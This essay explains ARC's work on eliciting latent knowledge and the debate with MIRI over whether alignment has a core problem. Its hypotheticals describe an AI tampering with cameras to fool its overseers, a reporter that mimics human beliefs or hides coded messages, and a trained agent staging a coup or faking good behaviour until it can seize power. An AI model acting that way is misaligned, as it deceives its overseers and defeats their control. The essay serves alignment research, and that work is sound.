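# Paul Christiano and the Alignment Research Center on whether AI alignment has a core problem

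## The dispute over a core problem, and what ELK asks

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system try to do what its developers and users intend. Researchers train models on human ratings, look inside neural networks, test models for deception and design ways to monitor them, but they disagree about whether alignment has one central difficulty. Some think it does, that most research avoids it, and that success elsewhere will not help much until it is solved. Others see many difficulties, which different people can work on separately and gradually reduce, one at a time.

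Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the best-known defender of the view that alignment has a central difficulty. In June 2022 he posted *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across the board, will kill everyone. MIRI's version has more than thirty numbered entries, so "one problem" simplifies his view, but he groups several related entries under the heading of central difficulties. Developers shape a model by scoring its outputs. Yudkowsky argues that good scores do not determine what goal the model ends up with internally, and that nobody has a general method for instilling a chosen goal or checking that the model has it. A model can also earn high scores by deceiving or replacing the people who give them. Developers would have to overcome these difficulties on the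 "first critical try", because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to try again. Yudkowsky also says that most researchers pick problems on which they can appear to succeed.

His colleague Nate Soares describes the core problem more specifically in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He argues that a model's capabilities will generalize further than its alignment. At some point, a system will become competent far outside the situations it met in training, but the good behaviour it learned in training will not carry over. His analogy is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented condoms even though they understand what they were selected for. Soares compares the problem's difficulty to that of mastering any other scientific field, and says he is pessimistic because he sees almost nobody working on the hard part. In a follow-up post, he granted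 that other problems are real and worth attacking, and that solving this one would be necessary but not sufficient. His claim that every workable plan has to get past this obstacle is weaker than the claim that alignment is one problem, and easier to defend.

Paul Christiano does not fit neatly on either side. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards outputs that people judge to be good. In April 2021, he wrote in *Announcing the alignment research center* that he was working full time on the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a new nonprofit. The U.S. Department of Commerce named him Head of AI Safety at the U.S. AI Safety Institute in April 2024, and he later served as technical lead, then as an adviser, at its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He returned to ARC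 as executive director in 2026. That September, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI, appointed him to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's own board.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He and Yudkowsky both see reason to worry. Much of their disagreement is about how the difficulty of alignment is distributed and how much of it people can work on in advance.

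ARC had proposed its own candidate for a central difficulty in December 2021, half a year before Yudkowsky's list. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of how to train an AI to report what it knows, including facts that humans cannot check. In the announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, ARC called ELK "central to alignment" and described its core as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

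### The SmartVault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the problem through an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to coordinate all the actuators against a clever thief, so the owner gives that job to an AI.

The AI has three parts. The first is a *predictor*, which takes the video so far (*v*₁) and a candidate sequence of actions (*a*), and estimates the probability of each video (*v*₂) that the camera might record next if the vault carries out those actions. The second is a model that learns to imitate people's judgements of whether the outcomes in some of these predicted videos are good. The third is a search procedure, which tries many action sequences and executes the one most likely to produce a *v*₂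 that the second model rates as good.

That calculation doesn't include the diamond itself. This is usually harmless, because the usual way to get a video of a safe diamond is to keep the diamond safe. But a sequence of actions that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds a false picture to the camera, produces an equally good video. If the sequence is too complicated for a person to follow, nobody will be able to tell from the actions what is wrong either. This can happen without the AI wanting to deceive anyone, because a wide enough search for good-looking videos can find ways to produce them by tampering.

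Christiano and colleagues think that adding independent sensors, such as more cameras, perhaps with some watching the others, is a sensible precaution, but they decline to rely on it for two reasons. First, a sophisticated enough system may find a plan that fools every sensor at once. Whether it can is a matter of luck and can't be known beforehand, and ARC wants a training method that works even in the worst case. Second, even if the sensors worked for a while, the owner would be using them to protect the diamond *from the vault's own AI*, which would keep searching for plans that get past them without revealing what it knows. Yudkowsky makes the same point about sensors in general. In the text that MIRI publishes, he writes that nobody knows a function of webcam input that picks out only worlds safe for the people outside the webcam's view.

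One could also refuse to build systems that choose plans humans cannot follow. ARC worries that if such systems turn out to be very effective, somebody will probably deploy them anyway.

The situation looks hopeful because the missing information is already inside the machine. To predict correctly that the camera will show a diamond after a thief has tampered with the camera, the predictor has to take the tampering into account somewhere. This is the "latent knowledge" of the title. The facts are also plain. Anybody understands what it means for a camera not to show what is in the room, and answering does not require a theory of what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". If the owner could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get a true answer, they could reject the plan on a "no" without understanding how the theft worked.

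### Two reporters with the same training score

To get answers, ARC adds a part called the *reporter*. The predictor works in roughly two stages, first inferring what is happening and then turning that into a video. The reporter branches off after the first stage, so it shares all of that stage's computation, and it turns the result into answers in human language.

Nobody can train the reporter directly on the cases that matter, because human labellers would get those wrong. The natural plan is to train it on easy cases. For example, a weak AI might run the vault, so that people can tell from the video and the actions exactly what happened, and any tampering is clumsy enough to spot. The hope is that if the reporter answers truthfully there, it will also do so in harder cases. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has an understanding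 of the scene, and translating it may be the most natural way to answer.

To see how it could fail, they suppose that the predictor reasons with a *Bayes net*, a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables depend on which. A node might stand for whether the diamond is in the room, or for the voltage on one wire. The predictor fixes the nodes for the first video and the actions, computes a joint probability distribution over all the others, and reads off the second video. In this simplified picture, human labellers also have a Bayes net, but with different nodes. They watch both videos, see the actions, infer what probably happened, and answer questions from the relevant nodes.

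ARC acknowledges that real neural networks are much messier, but argues that some part of a real model might well reason this way. ARC treats research as a game between someone who builds training methods and someone who breaks them, and under those rules a method fails if it fails in one plausible case. It would also be odd for a method to work on a messy network but fail on a tidy one, where an honest reporter is easy to picture.

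That honest reporter is the *direct translator*. It computes each node in the human's net from the matching nodes in the predictor's. For example, the human net might have a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a separate node for what occupies each point in space. The translator searches those points for the diamond and sets the human node to the value that fits. Then it answers the question from the human nodes, as a person would.

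The other possibility is the *human simulator*, which ignores nearly everything the predictor has worked out. It runs the human's own inference on only the two videos and the actions, and gives the answer a human observer *would* reach from them. The direct translator instead gives the answer the human *should* believe.

Now put the question "Is the diamond in the room?" to both.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
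|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief walks out with the diamond | The theft | No | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a lump of glass in full view | The swap | No | No | No |
| A complicated plan replaces it with a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | Yes, wrongly | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it after hijacking the camera feed | Diamond on its pedestal | Yes, wrongly | No | Yes |

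The first three rows are the kind of case that goes into the training set, and there the two columns of answers match. The data therefore give gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors, no reason to favor either reporter. The last two rows would separate them, but a person labelling those videos would write "yes", and training on that label would reward the wrong reporter. Labelling mistakes in the easy cases also favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them and the direct translator does not. ARC mostly sets such mistakes aside to give the method its best chance, and even then the data favor neither reporter. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter training would find. They do not claim it would be the human simulator, but they consider the uncertainty reason enough to worry about something meant to guard against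 catastrophe.

If training produces the human simulator, the owner gains nothing by asking it questions. The simulator's answers depend only on the videos and the actions, which were all the labellers had, so searching for plans that get a reassuring answer again means searching for plans that would fool a person. Yudkowsky's list includes a more general version of this point. He argues in the MIRI text that the best predictive explanation of human answers also predicts the systematic errors in them. ARC adds a case small enough to work through, in which one can write down the reporter one wants and ask what would make training choose it.

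### The narrow version

A critic could make almost any reporter fail by asking it an unclear question. ARC therefore restricts the problem to what it calls the narrow version of ELK, in which a failure counts only if it meets three conditions. First, the model must understand the question. It is enough that the model can predict what people would say about practically any hypothetical case that helps to fix the meaning of the words. Second, the answer must be unambiguously wrong, which usually means that the question concerns something concrete in the outside world and that the situation is a central example rather than a borderline one. Third, the model must know that the answer is wrong. The clearest sign of this is that the model correctly predicts the observable effects of an event while denying that the event took place.

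The convincing fake meets all three. A predictor that predicts that the camera will show a diamond *because* a replica now sits on the pedestal very likely represents the real one as gone. If it can also predict how people use the words "diamond" and "in the room", it has what it needs to answer.

Some of the examples in Christiano and colleagues show which questions the reporter must answer correctly. Suppose an AI describes the world in terms of physical fields that never stop changing, and someone asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. The right answer is yes, even though no single lasting object in the AI's model corresponds to "the chair". If somebody had removed the chair at 7:05 and put a lookalike in its place, the answer "the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it" would be plainly false. The reporter must answer correctly even when the AI describes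 the world in a foreign way, since the human's question has a clear answer in any vocabulary.

Suppose an AI's model attributes flu to viruses, while its users attribute it to miasma, or bad air. ARC would not accept the question "Was there miasma at the party?" as a counterexample to a proposed training strategy, because the question itself is too confused.

ARC most wants to learn from a reporter why things look normal. A person on camera may look well because they are well, because the camera points at a moving picture, because an actor has taken their place, or because tiny computers now control some of their neurons. The reporter only has to avoid endorsing the ordinary explanation when it is false. It doesn't have to describe the alternatives, which may involve technology that no human understands.

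Even under narrow ELK, a machine could influence people in ways that look random to them without the reporter giving an answer that counts as wrong, and ARC treats such subtle manipulation as a separate concern. Suppose Bob is asked to pick a number from one to ten and says seven because a tiny machine nudged a neuron. Narrow ELK accepts "chance" as the explanation, because people have no better account of how anybody picks a number. But if Bob names Paris as the capital of France, and a machine has replaced the part of his brain that would have remembered it, then "he learned it in school" is a failure.

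The condition about knowledge is the loosest of the three. ARC has no formal definition of what it means for a model to know something and for now relies on human judgement, which Christiano and colleagues admit is unsatisfying. They reply that the failures found so far do not depend on the definition. If the predictor's own net represents the diamond as being in a robber's pack and the reporter's answer puts it on the pedestal, there is little doubt that the reporter has failed to report what the predictor knows.

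## How ARC looks for a solution that survives the worst case

Christiano and colleagues search for an honest reporter by playing a game with two roles, a builder and a breaker. One round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy, such as training the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker describes a test case, meaning a way the predictor and the humans might reason, in which the strategy could fail.
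3. The builder says what the wanted reporter would do in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's story is implausible, and can ask for more detail in the hope of exposing a contradiction.

The builder needs a new strategy if the breaker's story holds up, and otherwise the breaker needs a new story. The builder usually starts with a loose idea, and the breaker tries to defeat every version of it at once. They fill in details only when the breaker gets stuck, much as mathematicians leave a proof informal when they are confident they could formalize it. ARC hopes to end with either a strategy that nobody can break on paper, which would then be ready for experiments, or a test case that defeats every proposed strategy and makes people doubt that ELK is possible.

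A strategy must also use only slightly more computation than training the same AI without it, because ARC wants to remove the economic incentive to build the unsafe version. Some of the counterexamples below depend on this limit.

The breaker's job is easy by design. In the comments on Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021), the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked how to tell when a failure story is compelling enough to go back to looking for algorithms. Christiano replied that he has "a pretty low bar" because he treats a story as plausible until someone proves it implausible.

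### Why demand so much

A method only has to work for the AIs people build, not for every conceivable AI. ARC asks for more mainly because a method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart people may work up to human level and break down soon afterwards, before anyone has a replacement. It may also be hard to study the failure, or get a clear warning of it, until the danger is close.

ARC also thinks that the worst case may be easier to work on. Researchers can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one. A strategy that has to work everywhere has to work in toy cases too, so they can focus on those, where it is easier to see what a model would do. Christiano compares the work to theoretical computer science, where people surprisingly often either solve a problem or find out why they can't. He put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure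 story at 25–50%, and thought that even a failed search would probably identify some simple hard cases. He also wrote that even with a really good algorithm, the applied work would probably be orders of magnitude larger than the theoretical work.

### Better training data

The human simulator, the reporter that outputs what a human observer would believe, scores well because its labels come from people watching a video. An obvious fix is to get labels from someone who knows more than they do.

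Suppose a trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the example with what really happened. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. A viewer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates the viewer gets this example wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

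The breaker answers with a human simulator that reasons more thoroughly. It still uses the human's model of the world, but it checks for all hundred flaws. It misses the operator's trick only when the predictor has missed it as well. The direct translator is then wrong too, so the two reporters again get the same training score. They give different answers only later, when the vault's AI finds an attack that no human concept covers, such as one that corrupts the computer's memory through a property of transistors that people don't understand.

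The builder can respond by helping people understand more. Several proposals would have AI systems help people judge work they could not check alone. In debate, for instance, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that such assistants are honest and can automate the ordinary work of science. The operator could then stage and correctly label tricks that no unaided person would think of.

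The cost limit matters here because gradient descent may acquire some knowledge at far lower cost than any process that people can follow. ARC gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a stronger successor might cost much less than training a model that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If so, the assistants that developers can afford will help people understand only part of what the model knows. A reporter that reasons like the best-informed people within that budget will pass every test but miss any tampering that depends on the knowledge those people lack.

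People might instead adopt what gradient descent finds. In *imitative generalization*, developers search over possible changes to the human's Bayes net, use a trained model to forecast how well people would predict after each change, and keep the change that helps most. Ideally this would add an account of transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. In the worst case, the best net has no "diamond" or "robber" nodes, so people using it could predict the video very well and still not know where to look up whether the diamond is there.

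Christiano's earlier version of this counterexample shows how the fifth step works. In his first story, the AI simulated the world atom by atom, which turned out to be impossible because the computer running the simulation would be part of the world it had to simulate. He kept the counterexample because the same difficulty arose in a revised story, where the AI used some shortcuts and its remaining concepts were merely unfamiliar to people.

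ARC calls the remaining problem *ontology identification*, which means finding which parts of the AI's model of the world correspond to human concepts. ARC uses the term for the simple case where the AI does inference in a probabilistic model, such as a Bayes net. An AI might think in atoms where people think in solid objects, or forecast events using principles of sociology that don't involve individual people. ARC worries most about messier mismatches, in which the AI uses concepts that are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of ours and that people have no good words for. Christiano and his colleagues credit researchers at MIRI with being interested in this problem long before they were.

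ARC thinks people could make some progress in understanding a foreign model. It compares the situation to aliens handing over the code that simulates our universe, along with the program that turns the simulation into video. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out that code, but might need only a few years to match its parts to familiar things. ARC still lacks a procedure for recognizing the right match in every case.

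They were also unsure how much of ELK this problem covers, guessing between 5% and 50% of the remaining difficulty. Much of the rest could lie in models that do their own learning or planning internally, which ARC set aside until it had an answer for the simpler case.

### Penalizing the wrong reporter

None of these datasets is sure to separate the two reporters, so ARC looked at how the reporters work inside. A regularizer adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

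total loss = loss on the questions + λ × penalty

Here λ sets how much the penalty counts. If both reporters answer every training question equally well, training should settle on the one with the smaller penalty.

A penalty on complexity should favor the direct translator over the human simulator, as long as the predictor is small. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. ARC's counterexample is a very large predictor. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, people see moving objects, but the predictor models individual cells. To translate, a reporter has to store the pattern of cells behind each object, and that description grows in step with the pattern. The human's rules of thumb about how objects move grow more slowly, so imitating the human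 is simpler when the objects are big enough.

**Computation time.** A large enough predictor can make the direct translator slower than the human simulator too, even though looking up an answer seems quicker than simulating a person's reasoning. Suppose the human simulator uses 1,000,000 units of computation per question, whatever the size of the predictor, and the direct translator uses 10 units for each node in the predictor's net.

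| Nodes in the predictor | Direct translator | Human simulator | Reporter the penalty favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | Direct translator |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Neither |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Human simulator |

Above 100,000 nodes, the penalty favors the wrong reporter, and by a growing margin. The weak point of the counterexample is its assumption that the human simulator needs the same amount of computation however large the predictor is. If the training questions forced the human simulator to solve harder inference problems as the predictor grew, so that it needed another 20 units of computation per node, the translator would need less computation than the simulator at every size. This is conceivable because the translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. ARC did not know how to build such a dataset but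 could not rule one out.

The predictor computes its video last. The direct translator can read the diamond's location earlier, but the human simulator needs the finished video. ARC therefore considered penalizing the reporter for its own computation and all the computation behind the values it reads. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen that rips long after the theft. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, while the simulator has to determine whether the screen will rip.

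Suppose a thief first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and only then decides whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, viewers are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the thief may still steal it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can tell either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so therefore finishes before an honest one.

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. If it finds the diamond by comparing node 38 with node 187, it produces nonsense when attached to a different predictor. A human simulator needs only the actions and the videos, so it works with almost any predictor, and ARC proposed penalizing reporters that work with many predictors. But a bad reporter could avoid the penalty by memorizing a description of the intended predictor and giving nonsense answers whenever it met another. Memorizing is easy if the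 description is short, and even a net with an enormous number of nodes can have a short description, just as a few laws can describe a world of many atoms.

**Inconsistency.** A bad reporter might also be detectable from inconsistencies among its answers to many questions. Suppose that a harmless-looking detail in a plan, such as reading one memory location repeatedly, helps to corrupt the camera. In ARC's example, the predictor predicts tampering in 49% of plans with this detail and a successful defense of the diamond in 1%. The direct translator reports those figures and says both happen together about 0.5% of the time, as expected for independent events. The human simulator answers as a human would who knows only that the diamond looks safe in half the cases and who finds tampering and a successful defense equally good explanations. It reports 25% for each but only 0.5% for both together,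 where independence would give about 6%. A person could learn to distrust answers with this pattern.

A cleverer bad reporter would adjust its answers to hide the pattern. To do that, it needs information about which way people's expectations are wrong, and getting this from the full predictor could take a lot of computation. In its counterexample, ARC supposes that a middle-sized model is enough to reveal the errors. This model is perhaps twice the size of the human's net, while the predictor's net is a trillion times the size of the human's.

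ARC thought some of these failures were less final than others. It saw the most promise in the penalties on computation, including the one on late variables, especially when combined with consistency checks. Even if these penalties failed to produce an honest reporter, they might force a dishonest one to contain a direct translator as a working part, which imitative generalization might then extract. The penalty on reporters that work with many predictors also looked useful where the reporter is much simpler than the predictor. ARC was most excited by a vaguer idea, which was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent and prefer one whose consistency comes from the predictor's knowledge over one that makes up consistent stories. Christiano gave a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

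### The prize contest

In early 2022, ARC paid outsiders to play the builder. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any strategy that ARC could not break with its existing counterexamples, and up to $50,000 for one that was new to ARC and either seemed promising enough or required a new idea to break. The post *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* described the contest as mostly a way for ARC to find researchers to hire.

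ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reported 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in prizes. ARC's *ELK prize results* reported a final count of 197 proposals, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. That total appears to include the first round, since it covers January and February and the list of winners repeats most of the earlier names. Nobody won $50,000. ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, but found that most explored approaches it had already considered.

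ARC gave prizes to strategies that it could defeat only by assuming something further about the world. The largest group of winners proposed rewarding a reporter when a second AI, with limited computing power, could use its answers. That defeats a human simulator that makes up random details to seem informative, but a reporter could hide a code in its phrasing. Entrants tried to close that channel by restricting the form of the answers and checking them against each other. ARC replied that the reporter could instead hide the code in what it says about facts that the observations leave open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC admitted that this was a substantial extra assumption, because hiding a code that way may take more computation than a reporter has. But leaving out questions about the moon would not close the channel, because the observations leave many other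 facts open wherever tampering is possible.

Sam Marks won $20,000 in the first round for proposing to require continuity. In a hypothetical series of thefts, the thieves put a fake screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames. The world hardly changes between the last two attempts, yet the human simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe". Penalizing such jumps would work if similar worlds looked similar inside the predictor. A predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences doesn't meet this condition, because a sentence with "not" added is almost the same but describes a very different world.

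Another winning approach was to train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, starting with one so simple that honesty is the easiest policy. The Alignment Research Center linked this to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a model that starts out honest will stay honest because each update is small. In ARC's counterexample, the predictor acquires a second, fundamentally different way of forecasting. The reporter then has to learn a new translation, and simulating a human may be easier to add.

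### What the method can miss

In the builder-breaker game, a merely possible case is enough to reject a strategy, even one that would have worked on every AI anyone builds. The game would have rejected the simplex method for linear programming, which is fast on most practical inputs but can take exponentially many steps on contrived ones. Under the contest rules, an entry had to work under several bad conditions all at once: the predictor is enormous but has a short description, translating it takes a lot of computation while simulating people takes little, and nobody can ever detect the tampering afterwards. The Alignment Research Center let entrants argue that some of these conditions could not hold together, but also said that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

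The game can also distort the search, because each accepted counterexample rules out the simpler proposals first and the builder moves on to more elaborate ones. An experiment might settle whether the simple proposals would fail on real networks.

Christiano answers the objection that his stories involve unrealistic models much as ARC defends Bayes nets. He adds that he has seen no alignment scheme that works *because* a model is complicated. Christiano and colleagues do allow that the messiness of real models could delay a method's failure. As a caricature, a method that fails at a billion parameters in the simple case might work until a trillion in a real one.

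That answers the objection about mess better than it answers another objection, that a network might reason largely in human concepts. Such a network would be easy to translate, and ARC gives up this advantage by planning for the worst case. ARC concedes that language models may well think mostly as people do, but says nobody knows enough to count on it. Christiano likewise thought that experiments might turn up facts that make alignment easier. He gave even odds that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and empirical work to proceed in parallel.

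ARC also keeps methods that the game rejects. If Christiano and colleagues had to protect a powerful AI system at short notice, they would train many reporters with different data and different penalties, and treat a plan as suspect if *any* of them reported tampering. One honest reporter would then be enough to expose it. They expected this to work plausibly well in straightforward cases, but almost certainly fail for large models that do their own optimization internally.

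Some readers doubted that a worst-case solution could exist. One commenter on *My research methodology* objected to Christiano's description of an AI that deceives and resists its makers as a strange failure, arguing that optimizing for almost any goal produces this behavior by default. Christiano changed the wording but kept the intuition. He wrote that well-written code should prevent a malicious zip file from making a computer record every keystroke and send it to a stranger, whatever the facts about compression turn out to be. He had no similar intuition that a bridge could be built to stand up even in the worst case. His optimism therefore depends on alignment being more like secure software than like a bridge, and he said it would be crazy to be confident based on that kind of intuition.

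ARC has since changed most of its technical agenda but kept this rule. *ARC's research agenda*, a critical essay from 2026, quotes ARC's Michael Winer as saying in June of that year that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The essay discloses that its author was turned down for a research program with ARC.

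## Whether solving ELK would solve most of alignment

An AI could describe a theft accurately and commit it anyway, so ARC needed an argument that honest reports would help make an AI's goals safe. Christiano and colleagues imagine that the most efficient way to train extremely intelligent AI is to have it bake delicious cakes. People score each cake from 1 to 10, and training rewards high scores. Once this AI, called Cakey, is smart enough, it launches a coup and forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 forever.

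ARC's plan is to get the skills and knowledge that Cakey would have developed without training an AI to maximize cake scores:

1. Search for instructions that would let a person with AI help bake equally good cakes. The search combines imitative generalization, which improves people's own model of the world, with amplification, which gives a person AI assistants that split hard questions into parts small enough to check.
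2. Use ELK to make sense of those instructions. The best ones might just tell people to run an opaque physics simulation, and someone then has to find out which parts of it correspond to "people" being "alive".
3. Have the assisted person score predicted futures by indirect normativity, which means defining a good outcome as one that wiser people would later endorse instead of writing down what is good.
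4. Train a new Cakey on those scores.

ARC believed that the ELK step contained much of the difficulty of the whole plan. That would make ELK central to alignment only if four things are true. First, rewarding outcomes that look good must be dangerous. Second, ELK and the other ingredients must together produce a reward that is safe to maximize. Third, the plain facts that narrow ELK covers must be enough for the scoring. Fourth, similar tools must help against a model that behaves well only during training, because even a perfect reward does not rule out such a model.

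### Testing the premises

In the Cakey story, a coup would earn a high reward, but training might not produce an AI that stages one, because the reward alone does not determine what a model learns. According to Christiano and colleagues, people who are optimistic about alignment tend to hold one of two views. Some expect ELK to be easy in practice, perhaps because models trained on easy questions will also answer hard ones honestly. Others expect ELK to matter only for superintelligent systems, and hope that by then weaker AIs, trained on work that people can check piece by piece, will have helped with the problem.

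ARC had met nobody who thought both that ELK would be a real problem and that leaving it unsolved would be fine. If ELK were a real problem and remained unsolved, people could not tell whether a complicated factory their AIs were building in Tanzania was making nanodrones to kill them. This is a good reason to think developers must solve or avoid ELK, but it is only weak evidence about how much of the total work ELK represents.

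Narrow ELK does not cover questions about how good an action's consequences would be, so ARC proposes using a chain of delegation to define a reward that is safe to maximize. The chain means that nobody has to judge the far future before they are ready. Suppose the AI is deciding whether to lock your door tonight. You ask the reporter about the two versions of yourself who might exist tomorrow, learn that one of them has missed a meal, and choose the other as your delegate. That person chooses the next delegate, and so on, with the AI predicting each choice. After many rounds, the AI takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

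The AI would need to keep people safe, acquire influence on their behalf and let them decide later how to use it, rather than predict in detail what distant people want. ARC assumes that these tasks are compatible and that people can accept a future in which AI mostly waits for them to work out what is good. Small mistakes could add up along the chain, but ARC points out that people already run this risk whenever they make choices that affect who they will be tomorrow.

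The scheme also needs answers to counterfactual questions, such as what you would say next week if the AI did one thing now and another later. Christiano and colleagues think it "fairly plausible" that answering such questions would remain an open problem after someone solved narrow ELK. The scheme also has to separate the person judging a future from the people living in it. Otherwise the AI could earn a high score by making those people easy to please.

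ARC argues that when things are going well, it is clear whether people are alive, healthy and happy, and that if the answer becomes ambiguous, something has already gone wrong.

Manipulation is harder to handle. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips shows you a ten-second advertisement, and five years later you decide to devote your time to making paperclips. You could look back over those five years and find nothing wrong. ARC suggests comparing you with the versions of yourself who saw other advertisements. You had no strong preference beforehand about which advertisement you saw, and nearly all the other versions think the paperclip future is bad, so your unusual conclusion should count for little.

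Averaging can also give the wrong answer. Suppose that people slowly go mad in any atmosphere slightly different from the one they are used to. Most possible versions of you would then be mad, so the procedure could treat madness as the proper result of reflection. ARC would add a presumption in favor of the conditions humans are adapted to. The argument that ELK holds most of the difficulty is weakest here, because the *reporter* may only have to supply plain facts, but the plan also needs counterfactuals and a judgement about which conditions are safe for human reasoning.

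The new Cakey might earn excellent scores in training only because it is waiting for a chance to seize power. ARC thinks this problem has the same structure as ELK. In both, an honest model and a dishonest one get the same training score, so developers need a penalty that favors the honest one. ARC also suggests using imitative generalization to learn what such an agent knows, without training the agent itself.

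The resemblance is real, but every penalty that ARC proposed for ELK had a counterexample, so ARC had no finished method to apply to this problem. Christiano and colleagues wrote only that a worst-case solution to ELK would "probably help put a significant dent" in the worst case of this problem.

ARC's researchers were also cautious about claiming that solving ELK would solve most of alignment. They called ELK "a good candidate" for the subproblem that contains the substance of alignment. They listed problems they were leaving out, including the complexity and incoherence of human values, the incentives of powerful optimizers, milder forms of optimization and the choice of a decision theory. They expected some of these to come up during work on ELK, and thought it would be easier to say what a solution should look like once a concrete case required one.

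Even if ELK were most of alignment, ontology identification, the part ARC had studied closely, might be as little as 5% of what remained. Christiano and colleagues had at first thought the hard core was finding any training objective that prefers an honest reporter to one that simulates a human. After several partial successes, they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty rather than many technical ones. Christiano gave even odds on a worst-case solution, which fits the view that ELK was a promising research bet better than the claim that it was alignment's core problem.

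### Soares's objection

Soares objected from the other direction in July 2022, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He argues with an imaginary defender of ELK and warns that he may be misrepresenting the real proposal. The defender proposes training a reporter alongside an increasingly capable AI, so that the reporter can reveal the first signs of deception and further training can remove them. Soares expects this to fail at the "sharp left turn", his name for the point where an AI's capabilities outrun its alignment.

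One reason is that the new capabilities might not come from gradient descent. Humans accumulated technology through culture rather than genes, and an AI might likewise improve in ways that training cannot quickly correct. Another is that the AI's concepts might suddenly become unreadable. Soares imagines someone scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The scans give a decent understanding of the visual cortex, but then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the tools can't interpret its thoughts about topology. A reporter that could still interpret the AI would have to be very capable itself, and developers would then need a way to keep the reporter accurate through the same transition.

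In the same post, Soares praises John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that facts about the world make certain concepts useful to any mind. He likes it because it aims to identify an AI's concepts in a way that survives changes in how the AI understands the world, which is close to what ARC means by ontology identification. His disagreement with ELK is therefore more about whether anyone can keep the concepts matched during a sudden jump in capability than about whether matching them matters.

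Christiano replied that he often thinks about capabilities that do not come directly from gradient descent, such as those an AI might gain by searching internally for good plans or working out better ways to think. He thought some of these were real problems but saw no dealbreaker. He argued that an aligned AI would try to stay aligned as it invented new ways of thinking, much as future humans would. To keep up with changing concepts, ARC hoped to start each step of training with a good reporter and find another good one by the end. He asked for a description of a particular computation on which this would fail.

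Another commenter objected that turning the problem into something concrete might be the hard part. Christiano compared this to telling a cryptographer not to bother with a known attack because the real danger is from unknown ones. He also said existing alignment strategies fail for more basic reasons, so nobody had yet seen one overcome every concrete problem and then fail at a sharp left turn.

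That is a fair reason not to treat the sharp left turn as an established obstacle. But Christiano's answer about new ways of thinking assumes the AI is already aligned, and Soares doubts that its alignment would last. Christiano defends ELK as a good problem to work on next, which is a weaker claim than saying it contains most of the difficulty of alignment.

### From honest answers to explanations

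ARC soon changed its approach. In late 2022, Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed explaining, from a model's internal computation, why it normally predicts that the camera will show a diamond, and then flagging any case in which it makes the same prediction for a different reason. This would only require detecting that the usual reason was missing, not translating the predictor's concepts into human ones.

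By 2024, ELK was one of two main subproblems in the Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, an overview by Jacob Hilton. The other was alignment robustness, which means keeping an AI aligned on inputs unlike those it met in training. In 2021, ARC had hoped that work on ELK would help with robustness, but by 2024 robustness was a goal in its own right. Hilton described "heuristic explanations" as underlying both. These are mathematical explanations of a network's behavior that a computer could find and use automatically, and they need not be as rigorous as proofs. ARC was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in its 2021 report.

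Explanations would also help with low probability estimation, which is estimating how often a model will do something too rare to show up in tests. In experiments on small language models, a method inspired by heuristic explanations beat naive sampling, but it did not beat methods that search for inputs that trigger the rare output.

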